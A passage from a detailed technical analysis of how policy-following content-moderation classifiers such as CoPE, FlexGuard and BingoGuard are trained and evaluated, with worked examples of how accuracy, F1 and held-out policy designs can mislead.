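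Policy B is a good test of the four rules because it is cross-cutting. It blocks 12 of the 30 disputed posts: open insults against the three groups (27 to 32) and microaggressions against them (39 to 44). A model that estimates strictness, and correctly infers that the policy blocks 12 disputed posts, will block the 12 most severe (21 to 32), but Policy B blocks only six of those. Suppose that a model with a built-in standard objects to threats and open insults against anyone, regardless of the text of Policy B. Suppose also that a model that reads the clauses misses one violation and blocks one post that it should allow.

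| Rule | Disputed posts blocked | Accuracy, all 100 posts | Accuracy, 30 disputed posts | F1, all 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the permissive extreme | none | 88% | 60% | 0.77 |
| Copy the restrictive extreme | 21–50 | 82% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Estimate one strictness level | 21–32 | 88% | 60% | 0.81 |
| Built-in standard, no adjustment | 21–38 | 82% | 40% | 0.74 |
| Read the clauses, with two errors | 11 of the right 12, and one other | 98% | 93% | 0.97 |

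Over all 100 posts, a model that has learned nothing about intermediate policies can be 88% accurate, because 70 posts have the same label under both extremes and almost any model gets those right. On the 30 disputed posts alone, the accuracy gap between copying and reading grows from 10 points to 33. F1 can also obscure failures. Here, a model gets a decent-looking F1 of 0.81 even though it blocks all six threats against the other seven groups, which the policy allows, and misses all six microaggressions that the policy bans.

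Accuracy on disputed posts still needs a baseline, because the score a model gets by copying one extreme depends on how many of those posts the policy allows. Policy B allows 18 of the 30, so a model that copies the permissive extreme scores 60%. If the policy allowed 27, the same model would score 90%. An experimenter can choose policies that block about half the disputed posts, or compute accuracy separately for posts to block and posts to allow and average the two. With that average, copying either extreme always scores 50%.

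Testing with a single-scale policy would not have shown the difference between reading a policy and estimating its strictness. For example, a Policy C that bans threats against all ten groups and open insults against the original three would block posts 1 to 32, the same number as Policy B. The strictness estimate that scored 60% on the disputed posts under Policy B would score 100% under Policy C.

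### A decisive test

To test the claim about intermediate policies, a developer has to keep the whole middle range out of training. Holding out policies at random, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did, is not enough. Suppose the training set contains every single-scale policy except the one that blocks posts 1 to 35. A model could copy the policy that blocks posts 1 to 34 and get 29 of the 30 disputed posts right. A stricter design would train only on policies that block at most three or at least 27 of the disputed posts, and test on those that block between 10 and 20. The training set should also leave out partial versions of the test policies and other texts that describe the middle range.

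Keeping intermediate policies out of pretraining is not practical, since a model trained on much of the web has probably seen the published rules of several large platforms, and most of those rules are moderate. Testers can get around this by writing policies with combinations that no platform uses, such as a rule that protects left-handed people and beekeepers from open insults but not from threats. The permissive and restrictive training policies would then have to mention these groups too, because otherwise the test would measure extrapolation.

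The test set needs cross-cutting policies, ideally in pairs that block equally many posts. Policies B and C are such a pair, and they disagree on 12 disputed posts. Replacing one text with the other should therefore change 12 verdicts if the model applies the clauses, and none if it estimates strictness. This comparison doesn't require knowing the model's own ranking of severity, which an experimenter can't observe directly.

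Two controls show how much of a score comes from the policy text. In the blank-policy control, the model receives the posts without a policy, so its score must come from its built-in standard or from guessing. In a control of this kind in *LPG* (2026), removing all the rules cut the accuracy of three models by 12 to 20 points. In the wrong-policy control, the experimenter gives the model Policy C but scores its answers against the labels for Policy B. A model that follows the policy text perfectly falls from 100% to 60% on the disputed posts, because it correctly applies the wrong policy. A model that estimates strictness scores 60% with either policy.

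Three further comparisons help to interpret the result. Testing the same model before fine-tuning shows what it could already do. Training a model on the middle range too shows how well this type of model can do. People should also label the disputed items, using the same texts as the model, because items near the edge of a policy are often hard. With people at 90% on Song and colleagues' held-out policies, a model at 88% would be close to the practical limit.

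Experiments should also vary the number of training policies, for example from two to eight, 32 and 128, while holding the total number of examples constant, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If training on two extremes works as well as training on 128 policies, the model could probably already interpret the policy text and only needed to stop ignoring it. If performance rises with the number of policies, the extremes alone do not teach enough. Another useful test would compare a set of policies that differ only in strictness with an equally large set in which conduct and protected groups vary separately. If the second set produces much better results on cross-cutting policies, developers would know which policies to add.

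Finally, the test needs enough items. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent items is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy near 60%, the margin is about 18 points with 30 items and 5 points with 400. Thirty disputed posts are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 93%, but not from 75%, which a model might score by reading some clauses and guessing at others.

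Those figures assume that errors are independent, but errors under a single policy usually aren't. A model that misreads one exception will get every post under that exception wrong. Testing 400 items across 40 policies therefore gives much more information about intermediate policies in general than testing 400 items under one. Song and colleagues' held-out set has 1,000 items but only 12 policies, so it measures performance on those 12 far more precisely than performance on new policies in general.

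## CoPE: training on policies that contradict one another

Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner began work on CoPE at Stanford University and later founded Zentropi. In December 2025, they and four co-authors from Stanford described their method, Contradictory Example Training, which trains a model on the same posts under several policies that require different labels. They base their claim about intermediate policies on their first model, CoPE-A-9B, which has nine billion parameters. The strength of their evidence depends on which policies they used for training, which they kept for testing, and how they labelled the posts.

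### One moderate policy and its variants

Chakrabarti and colleagues covered seven harm areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They chose areas where they could find posts ranging from mild to extreme, because strict and lenient policies mostly agree about extreme posts. They used only English text and yes-or-no verdicts, and left out any criterion that would require checking a fact or guessing the writer's intent.

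In each area they first wrote a "seed" policy of moderate strictness, because moderate policies usually have many inclusions and exceptions to add to, cut or narrow. From each seed they made four more versions, ranging from highly permissive to extremely strict. They also reworded every version so that policies that share an idea express it differently.

In some areas they then made three to five small variants of each of these five policies. Each variant leaves out particular subcategories or definitions, such as one protected group, and keeps the rest of the wording. They did this to make the model respond to small changes in the policy text that change the correct label. An area that went through both stages had roughly 15 to 25 policies.

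Here is an invented example with six hate-speech policies and one post about people from a made-up country: "Norlanders are too stupid to run a shop".

| Version | What it prohibits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Most permissive | Threats of violence against listed nationalities | 0 |
| Permissive | Threats, and calls to expel them | 0 |
| Seed | All of that, and insults to their intelligence, unless the writer quotes an insult to criticise it | 1 |
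| Strict | All of that, and stereotypes, with the same exception | 1 |
| Most strict | All of that, and small slights, with no exceptions | 1 |
| Small variant of the seed | The same as the seed, but with Norlanders deleted from the list | 0 |

Each row is one training example, made up of a policy, a post and a label. A model could fit the first five rows by estimating how strict each policy is. The last row is harder to fit that way, because the variant is as strict as the seed about every other nationality. In the areas without small variants, CoPE-A trained on at most five policies that differed mainly in strictness, and a model could recognise each one by its distinctive wording.

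Seven areas with five to 25 policies each make 35 to 175 policies in total. According to the documentation of *CoPE-A*, the training data contain about 60,000 labels, or roughly 340 to 1,700 labelled posts per policy. So the data contain many posts but fairly few policies. Zhang and colleagues' small models needed at least 300 instructions to generalise. A pretrained model may well need far fewer policies, but Chakrabarti and colleagues did not test how CoPE-A's accuracy changes with the number of policies.

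### Binocular Labeling

Every new policy needs its own labels for the same posts, and labelling them by hand would have taken a very long time. Chakrabarti and colleagues instead used a procedure called Binocular Labeling, which compares the labels a machine gives under two wordings of the same policy.

A person drafts the policy, and the language model Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in words as different as possible while keeping the meaning. After the team tidies up the rewrite, a moderation tool called SafetyKit labels a collection of posts under the rewritten policy and then under the original. SafetyKit runs OpenAI's GPT-4 in several passes and writes out its reasoning. The team reviews only the posts whose two labels differ and keeps the label more faithful to the original policy. These disagreements often reveal an ambiguous phrase or a case the draft did not cover. The team revises the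 draft and repeats the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9. People then resolve the remaining discrepancies.

For the stricter and looser versions, the team swapped the two texts in the last round and used the machine's rewrite as the final policy. This is why the five policies in an area are worded so differently.

The procedure saves a great deal of work. If SafetyKit flags 200 of 1,000 posts under each wording and the F1 between the two sets of labels is 0.90, the labels differ on 40 posts. The team reads those 40 and accepts the labels on the other 960 without reading them.

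The 960 include any mistake that SafetyKit makes under both wordings. For example, a lenient policy might allow insults, but GPT-4 might still flag the nastiest ones because of its safety training. Rewording the policy would probably not change that, so the labels would match and nobody would review them. The same mistakes would then appear in both the training and the test labels, and CoPE-A would be scored as correct for reproducing them. These errors matter most for the claim about intermediate policies because they occur where a policy departs from the usual idea of harm.

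Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted to guarantee that people applying the same policy would agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, but they applied that threshold to the agreement between GPT-4's labels under two wordings of the policy. High agreement is useful evidence that the policy is clear. However, people might still read both wordings differently from GPT-4, and the paper gives no separate figure for agreement between people.

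### An adapter that outputs one digit

CoPE-A consists of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, and a small add-on trained on the triplets. Chakrabarti and colleagues used a technique called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them, while LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

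W′ = W + BA

For example, suppose W has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, or about 12.8 million numbers. If B is 3,584 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,584, then BA has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain only about 115,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training changes only these numbers. (CoPE-A's internal vectors have 3,584 entries, but the 16 is only for illustration.) The add-on, called an adapter, is small enough to distribute separately, and users combine it with their own copy of Gemma 2.

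CoPE-A outputs a single token, 0 or 1, and takes less than 0.2 seconds on an A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. The policy and the post together can't exceed about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Bluesky's policy fits, but X, TikTok and Meta would have to split or shorten theirs.

Chakrabarti and colleagues compared CoPE-A with four other models but not with the original Gemma 2, which would have been easy to test because removing the adapter restores it. They gave the policy text to GPT-4o, a large general model that OpenAI released in 2024, and to Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta about the size of CoPE-A. They tested the other two, the fixed-taxonomy classifiers Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, only on policies that matched the classifiers' own categories.

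### Results against GPT-4o

The test used posts and policies that were not in the training data. The scores below are percentages, and the second and fourth columns list precision, then recall.

| Test set | CoPE-A, precision / recall | CoPE-A, F1 | GPT-4o, precision / recall | GPT-4o, F1 | Llama Guard 3, F1 | ShieldGemma, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89 / 93 | 91 | 97 / 78 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
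| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80 / 88 | 84 | 91 / 78 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 93 / 87 | 90 | 64 / 89 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 96 / 83 | 89 | 95 / 72 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 83 / 93 | 88 | 84 / 93 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 69 / 78 | 73 | 100 / 17 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE-A matched or beat GPT-4o on every set, with perhaps 1% of the parameters. It also did far better than Llama 3.1 8B, whose F1 ranged from 49 on toxicity to 74 on Ethos. Llama found nearly all the violations but flagged so many harmless posts that its precision never exceeded 62%. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they evaluated all seven harm areas, but their tables omit violent threats and drug sales.

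The largest gap was in harassment, where GPT-4o flagged only real violations but missed 83% of all violations. This is odd because the labels came largely from SafetyKit, which runs a model from the same family. SafetyKit's repeated passes may explain the difference, or people may have corrected many of the labels. Harassment was also CoPE-A's weakest area, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the labels were inconsistent or harassment was hard to judge.

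CoPE-A had an advantage on the internal sets because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. If a policy doesn't specify how to treat sarcasm, for instance, CoPE-A could learn from the training labels how SafetyKit and the reviewers usually treated it, while GPT-4o had only the policy. Most of this advantage disappears on Ethos, a public collection of hate speech that other researchers labelled, where the two models tied at 84.

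Chakrabarti and colleagues interpret the Ethos result as a sign that CoPE-A generalises well to policies unlike those in its training. But Llama Guard 3 scored 83 and ShieldGemma 82 on the same set, using definitions of hate speech fixed during their own training. Both classifiers adapt poorly to new policies yet came within two points of CoPE-A, so a model needs little more than an ordinary understanding of hate speech to do well on Ethos.

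Toxicity is a better test of whether a model departs from its usual standard. The industry commonly defines toxic content as anything likely to make people leave a discussion. In a November 2025 post, reproduced on webfan.website's *Blog.zentropi.ai*, Zentropi objects that this definition leaves moderators to guess how people will react. Its own policy covers hostile language, such as belittling or condescension, aimed at someone in the conversation. It excludes attacks on public figures and harsh criticism of someone's work. Many definitions would count calling a senator an idiot as toxic, but Zentropi's would do so only if the senator were in the conversation.

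A model that used the ordinary meaning of "toxic" would find most of the violations but also flag many allowed posts. GPT-4o's 89% recall and 64% precision fit this pattern. CoPE-A's 93% precision shows that it applied the narrower definition, but it may have learned that definition during training rather than from the policy it was given. Chakrabarti and colleagues defined toxicity narrowly for the whole area, so the training policies probably contained the same restriction as the held-out ones. Testing CoPE-A on a policy that prohibits insults to public figures and allows insults to participants would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had memorised Zentropi's definition would get most of the verdicts wrong.

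### What the held-out policies can show

Chakrabarti and colleagues held out a random selection of posts and a random selection of policy variations. This is stricter than the usual practice of holding out only posts, and it rules out CoPE-A having memorised the verdicts for each policy. They conclude that their results "validate the central premise" that contradictory examples teach a model to interpret policies.

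Chakrabarti and colleagues built their own test partly because most public collections come without the instructions that the labellers followed. A model's errors on them may only mean that it was applying a policy the labellers never saw. The researchers also point out that there was no accepted measure of how steerable a classifier is, and no benchmark for comparing models' steerability. They invited others to develop both, and they released the model so that others could test it.

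Still, holding out policies at random does not remove the middle range from training. The seed policies were moderate by design, and training used moderate policies as well as extreme ones. Even if the random draw removed one seed from training, small variants of it could remain. The decisive test requires a model trained only on the extremes, so CoPE-A's scores can't show whether such a model would handle the policies in between.

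A held-out policy can also be nearly identical to one in the training set. Suppose a training policy protects ten groups, and 200 test posts attack them, 20 for each group. The held-out variant drops one group, so only 180 posts violate it. A model that overlooks the change will still flag all 200. Its precision is 180/200 = 0.90 and its recall is 1.00, so its F1 is 0.95, higher than any of CoPE-A's scores in the 2025 paper. If the variant drops five groups, the same model's F1 falls to 0.67. A high score on held-out variants is therefore informative only if the variants change many labels, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report how many labels each one changed.

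CoPE's developers say they computed scores for each policy as well as for each area, but the tables in their December 2025 paper have only one row per model for each area. An F1 of 91 on hate speech could therefore come from similar scores under every policy, or from very high scores under the strictest and most lenient policies and much lower ones under those in between.

The CoPE paper also does not test which part of the training helped. Training on 60,000 labels from any set of policies would teach a model the answer format, the language of internet forums and Zentropi's usual definitions. Training a second copy of Gemma 2 on the same number of labels, with each post appearing under only one policy, would have measured the effect of the contradictions. A third copy trained on fewer policies would have shown how much variety matters. Zentropi's documentation for its next model refers to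 experiments of this kind, called ablations, in the CoPE paper, but the December 2025 version of the paper contains none.

Zentropi has published one example in which CoPE-A's verdict depends on the policy. It appeared in a March 2026 description of an experimental tool that uses CoPE-A's internal activity to predict a violation before the text is complete. The example was a post complaining about an incompetent colleague, with several insults. CoPE-A gave it a violation score of 1.000 under a policy against personal insults and 0.000 under a policy against explicit threats of violence. A classifier with a single fixed definition of abuse could not give both verdicts. But the two policies are about different subjects, so a model could get both right by recognising the subject. Two policies that differ only in which insults they allow would be a much harder test.

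### CoPE-B

Zentropi released CoPE-B-A4B in May 2026. It is built on Gemma 4, a newer Google model with 25.2 billion parameters. Each layer uses only eight of its 128 sub-networks to process a token, so the model uses 3.8 billion parameters per token and runs about as fast as a much smaller model. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens, enough for even Meta's full policy.

The training set included permissive, moderate and strict policies in each area, so it again covered the middle range. The test used new posts and new policies, but a policy counted as new if its exact text was not in the training set, so a training policy with one clause deleted would count as new. A language model produced the reference labels in several passes.

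Zentropi's documentation includes F1 scores for 18 models. The table below shows four of them, including Gemma 4 without Zentropi's training and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Harm area | CoPE-B | CoPE-A | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
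| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The comparison with Gemma 4 is the most useful because it shows the effect of Zentropi's training on the same underlying model. The average score rose by 0.05. Toxicity gained the most (0.15), followed by violence (0.12), self-harm (0.09) and harassment (0.07). Hate speech barely changed, and the scores for drugs and sexual content fell. Without toxicity, the average gain would be only 0.03. Gemma 4 could evidently apply many of these policies already, and the training helped most where Zentropi's definition is furthest from the usual one.

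CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 also depends on the toxicity policies. GPT-5.4 found every violation of them, but 59% of the posts it flagged were allowed under those policies. Averaged over the other six areas, both models have an F1 of about 0.81, with GPT-5.4 very slightly ahead. Matching a much larger model at a fraction of the cost is still useful to an operator, but it doesn't show that CoPE-B is better at following policies in general.

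Willner thinks large general models do worse on some policies because they tend to classify content according to their own safety training, while CoPE learned to interpret the policy without strong biases of its own. The 2026 results fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an average recall of 0.95, with precisions of 0.68 and 0.65, so they mostly erred by flagging too much. But models that flag borderline content by default would produce the same pattern. If Willner is right, the extra flags should be concentrated under the lenient policies. Testing that would require separate scores for lenient and strict policies.

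Some of the differences between models are probably due to chance, because the test sets appear to be small. To two decimal places, all 18 models' recalls match multiples of 1/30 for drugs and 1/39 for violence, which suggests that the sets had about 30 and 39 violating posts. At those sizes, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points for a recall of 0.90 on drugs and about 13 points for a recall of 0.79 on violence. All the models labelled the same posts, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than these margins suggest. Even so, a lead of 0.05 in one area means little, and so does the 0.01 difference between the averages of CoPE-A and CoPE-B.

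CoPE-A's scores changed considerably between Zentropi's two evaluations. From the 2025 paper to the 2026 evaluation, its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.81 for hate speech and from 0.90 to 0.77 for toxicity, but rose from 0.89 to 0.95 for sexual content. The model was the same, so the changes must come from the test posts, the policies or the labels. An operator who chose CoPE-A for its score of 0.91 on hate speech could not have counted on similar accuracy under other policies.

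Zentropi says CoPE-B's main improvement is better steerability, meaning it follows different policies on the same content more closely than CoPE-A did. An average F1 score can't show this, and Zentropi says it will publish a separate steerability benchmark. The benchmark would be the most relevant evidence yet if it includes moderate policies unlike those in training and reports their scores separately.

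### Rewriting the policy to suit the model

CoPE-B did worse than CoPE-A on sexual content, and Zentropi advises operators to fix this by writing a policy that closely matches their own labelled examples. Zentropi also warns that a policy tuned for CoPE-A may need different phrasing for CoPE-B, because the new model picks up finer distinctions in the text. The company's platform can automate much of this work by suggesting changes to the policy and flagging labels that may be wrong. According to the company's blog, some early customers went from about 60% accuracy to over 90% this way.

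Tuning a policy's wording against labelled examples is sensible, because many first drafts are unclear and a clearer text also helps human moderators. But accuracy after tuning shows only that some wording leads the model to the right labels. The claim about intermediate policies concerns newly written policies, which may have no labels to tune against. The starting figure of about 60% may be closer to what an operator would get with such a policy, although these teams had no policy experts, and the errors could come from poor drafts or wrong labels as well as from the model.

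### Tests outside Zentropi

Outside organisations have also run the models. ROOST measured CoPE-B's speed and found it answers in well under a second on ordinary graphics processors, even with a long policy. ROOST did not report accuracy. It noted that builders lack reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, a problem that is harder for models that accept any policy.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, installed CoPE-A and then CoPE-B on its own servers to evaluate them. Its engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*, describes a trial in which they gave CoPE-B a one-sentence policy against spam and a message promising a $10,000 prize. The model flagged the message in 0.16 seconds. Almost any spam filter would do the same, so the trial showed little more than that the installation worked. The engineers then gave access to colleagues who were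 refining their own policies.

Outsiders can't reanalyse Zentropi's results because the company has not released the test data. In June 2026, it listed no public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. But anyone can download both text models, and Zentropi has published a reference policy for each of the seven harm areas. A tester could write stricter, looser and cross-cutting versions of these policies, have people label new posts under each one, and report the scores for the disputed posts separately.

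## Strictness as a single scale

An operator who only wants to make a policy stricter or looser may not need a model that reads policies. A model can instead score the severity of each item, and software can block every item that scores at or above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the policy stricter. The operator can apply any single-scale policy by choosing the right cut-off.

Microsoft and Google already offer filters of this type. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes one that grades violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and blocks medium and high by default. Google's *Safety settings* describes one that lets developers who use its Gemini models choose "Block few", "Block some" or "Block most" for each category.

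### Probability is not severity

Google's settings for Gemini developers are based on the probability that content is unsafe, and Google warns that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still do severe harm. For example, a vague message that might be a bomb threat is probably harmless but very serious if it is real, while a mild swear word certainly breaks a rule against swearing but does little harm. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the company's cloud service provides both probability and severity scores and uses severity by default.

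Many safety classifiers provide only a probability. They answer "safe" or "unsafe", and a developer can calculate how strongly the model favours "unsafe" from its internal scores z for the two words:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a product that lets an operator choose a cut-off on p, with suggested values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Changing the cut-off adjusts strictness properly only if p rises with severity, and ordinary training does little to ensure that. If the training labels treat both a plain insult and a death threat as violations, a model that has learned to separate safe from unsafe items should put p close to 1 for both.

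Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) checked this in *BingoGuard* with chatbot answers to harmful requests. They graded the answers from 0 (safe) to 4 on scales for 11 topics, using seven considerations such as whether an answer discusses, explains or encourages the harm. On privacy, for instance, general instructions count as level 2, detailed ones as level 3 and ready-to-use ones as level 4. For both Llama Guard 3 and their own model, BingoGuard, the average p for unsafe answers was above 0.9 at every level. The test set had 279 requests with several answers each. Ranking each request's answers by p gave a different order from ranking them by severity for 56 requests with Llama Guard 3 and 80 with BingoGuard.

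Yin and colleagues therefore also trained BingoGuard to predict the level directly. Its F1 averaged 0.78 across the four harmful levels, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o given five worked examples. People also find the levels hard to apply. The annotators' agreement on 200 answers was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Models that reason in writing before giving a verdict have a different problem, which is that their scores can cluster at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero or one, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the answer. Moving the cut-off then changes almost no verdicts until it reaches one of those clusters, where it changes too many at once. When the cut-off allowed only 1% of harmless items to be flagged, the model kept about a tenth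 of its recall.

### FlexBench

In February 2026, Ding and colleagues released FlexBench, a test of how well models handle changes in strictness. It has 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot answers, all in English and taken from public test sets. Half of each set is benign, and the other half is split equally among the low, moderate, high and extreme severity tiers. The strict regime blocks everything of low severity or above, the moderate regime blocks moderate severity or above, and the loose regime blocks only the high and extreme tiers.

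A language model proposed a category and tier for each item, two people checked the proposal in turn, and a senior annotator settled any disagreement. The human labels matched the model's proposals for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers, so the checking changed many labels.

Ding and colleagues used a small validation set to choose a separate cut-off for each existing safety classifier in each regime. They gave general models, such as GPT-5 and ByteDance's Doubao, written instructions instead of cut-offs. The table shows F1 scores for some of these systems and for Ding and colleagues' own model, FlexGuard, with fixed cut-offs and with cut-offs tuned on the validation set. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, and WildGuard are openly available classifiers.

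| Model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Answers: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| BingoGuard | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
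| FlexGuard, fixed cut-offs | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Ding and colleagues report that scores on prompts dropped between each model's best and worst regime by 19.2% for Qwen3Guard, 15.7% for BingoGuard and over 8% for GPT-5. These are percentages of the best score, so Qwen3Guard lost 16 points and GPT-5 lost about 7. (The scores in their results table give 16.5% for BingoGuard.) BingoGuard's drop was far smaller on answers, at under 4 points, perhaps because Yin and colleagues had trained it to grade the severity of answers but not of prompts.

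The moderate regime was rarely the hardest for the systems that Ding and colleagues tested. On prompts, only Llama Guard 3 scored lowest there. On answers, WildGuard scored lowest there, and every other system scored highest.

GPT-5's scores are weak evidence of whether it can follow a moderate policy. In the instructions that Ding and colleagues printed, the strict and moderate versions for prompts are identical, and so are the moderate and loose versions for answers. If they used these texts, GPT-5 judged prompts by the same standard in the strict and moderate regimes, and that standard happened to fit the moderate labels better.

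### How the share of unsafe items changes F1

The share of unsafe items in FlexBench falls from 50% in the strict regime to 37.5% in the moderate one and 25% in the loose one. This lowers F1 even if a model is equally good at all three. Take a detector that always catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones:

| Regime | Unsafe prompts | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
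|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 750 | 675 | 125 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Loose | 500 | 450 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The detector's F1 falls by 9% of its best score with no loss of skill, which is about as large as GPT-5's reported gap. (It can't explain that gap, though, since GPT-5 did best in the moderate regime.)

The same arithmetic could account for most or all of Qwen3Guard's drop on prompts, from 0.83 to 0.67. A detector that catches 83% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 17% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.83 in the strict regime and 0.71 in the loose one. A detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 27% also has an F1 of 0.83 in the strict regime, but 0.66 in the loose one, so the changing share of unsafe prompts would explain the whole drop. The published F1 scores alone aren't enough to tell which case is closer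 to the truth.

Some of the drop may still be real. All the prompts allowed in the strict regime are benign, but a third of those allowed in the loose regime are of low or moderate severity, which makes them easier to mistake for violations. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately, or giving each regime the same share of unsafe items, would show how much harder this makes the task.

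F1 also rewards flagging everything. A model that does so has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share π of unsafe items, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which is 66.67% in the strict regime and 54.55% in the moderate one. Llama Guard 3's F1 matches the strict value for both prompts and answers, and WildGuard's matches the moderate value for answers. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that flagging everything gives the highest expected F1 when a classifier's scores contain no information. WildGuard's scores did contain information, because its untuned verdicts on the same answers had an F1 of 78%. The tuning had apparently gone wrong, so WildGuard's F1 after tuning, the worst for answers in the moderate regime, is little evidence about moderate policies.

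A good score in the moderate regime is weak evidence too. A model that perfectly applied the strict policy, whatever regime the operator asked for, would catch all 750 unsafe prompts in the moderate regime and wrongly flag the 250 low-severity ones. Its F1 would be 0.86, higher than any system in the table scored in that regime. A model that always applied the loose policy perfectly would score 0.80. The strict and loose policies disagree on the 500 prompts of low or moderate severity, and each of these models would get exactly half of them right. Ding and colleagues don't give separate results for those prompts.

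### How FlexGuard learns a severity score

FlexGuard is an 8-billion-parameter model that writes some reasoning, then a category of harm and a severity score from 0 to 100. Ding and colleagues trained it on two public datasets labeled only as safe or unsafe, so they had to produce the severity scores themselves.

A language model scored each item using a detailed rubric that divides the scale into five bands of 20 points, one for each tier. The model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, was chosen from three that were compared with human annotators on 1,000 items. It agreed with people on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. The agreement rates for the FlexBench labels are identical, so Doubao may have proposed those labels as well.

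They then adjusted the scores to fit the original labels. If an item was labeled "safe", they multiplied its score by 0.4, which put it between 0 and 40. If it was labeled "unsafe", they multiplied its score by 0.6 and added 40, which put it between 40 and 100. An item that Doubao scored at 70 therefore ended up at 28 if it was labeled "safe" and at 82 if it was labeled "unsafe".

FlexGuard first learned to imitate the reasoning and the adjusted scores. Ding and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight outputs for each item and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward for an output is

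R = c + 2 − 4 × |ŝ − s| / E

where s is the target score, ŝ is the model's score and E is the largest error possible for that target. The term c is +1 if the category is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a target of 70, E is 70, so a score of 56 with the right category earns 1 + 2 − 4 × 14/70 = 2.2. A score of 0 with the right category earns −1. Near misses therefore earn more than wild guesses, which a reward for the correct verdict alone would not ensure.

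An operator can apply FlexGuard with the rubric's own cut-offs, which are 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. An operator with some labelled examples can instead try every cut-off and keep the one with the highest F1. With tuned cut-offs, FlexGuard's F1 averaged 0.82 on prompts and 0.80 on answers across the three regimes. The best of the other systems were Doubao-1.8 on prompts and GPT-5 on answers, both with an average of 0.77.

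The severity scores seem to account for much of this. When Ding and colleagues trained the same underlying model only on safe and unsafe labels and tuned its cut-offs, it averaged 0.64 on prompts. Training it to imitate the adjusted scores raised that to 0.78, and reinforcement learning added the rest. FlexGuard also had an advantage over its competitors because its training scores and the test labels were based on the same rubric. On public test sets that other researchers had labelled as safe or unsafe, it averaged 0.84 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard's looser setting and slightly below BingoGuard.

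FlexGuard was trained directly for the moderate regime. The adjustment placed every "safe" item at or below 40 and every "unsafe" item at or above it, so the moderate cut-off matches the boundary between the original labels. Tuning the cut-off lowered F1 by about half a point on both prompts and answers.

The loose cut-off of 60 had no such support, and tuning it raised F1 on answers from 0.77 to 0.82. The adjustment may have caused the poor fit at 60. If Doubao rated an item as moderate, say at 50, and its source label was "unsafe", the adjustment raised its score to 70. This put the item above the loose cut-off, although the loose regime is meant to allow moderate items. An operator who wants a policy at some other point on the scale may therefore need labelled examples to find the right cut-off.

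FlexGuard scores each item without seeing a policy. On all three FlexBench regimes, it can still match or beat models that read instructions, so a model can score well on policies like these without reading them.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

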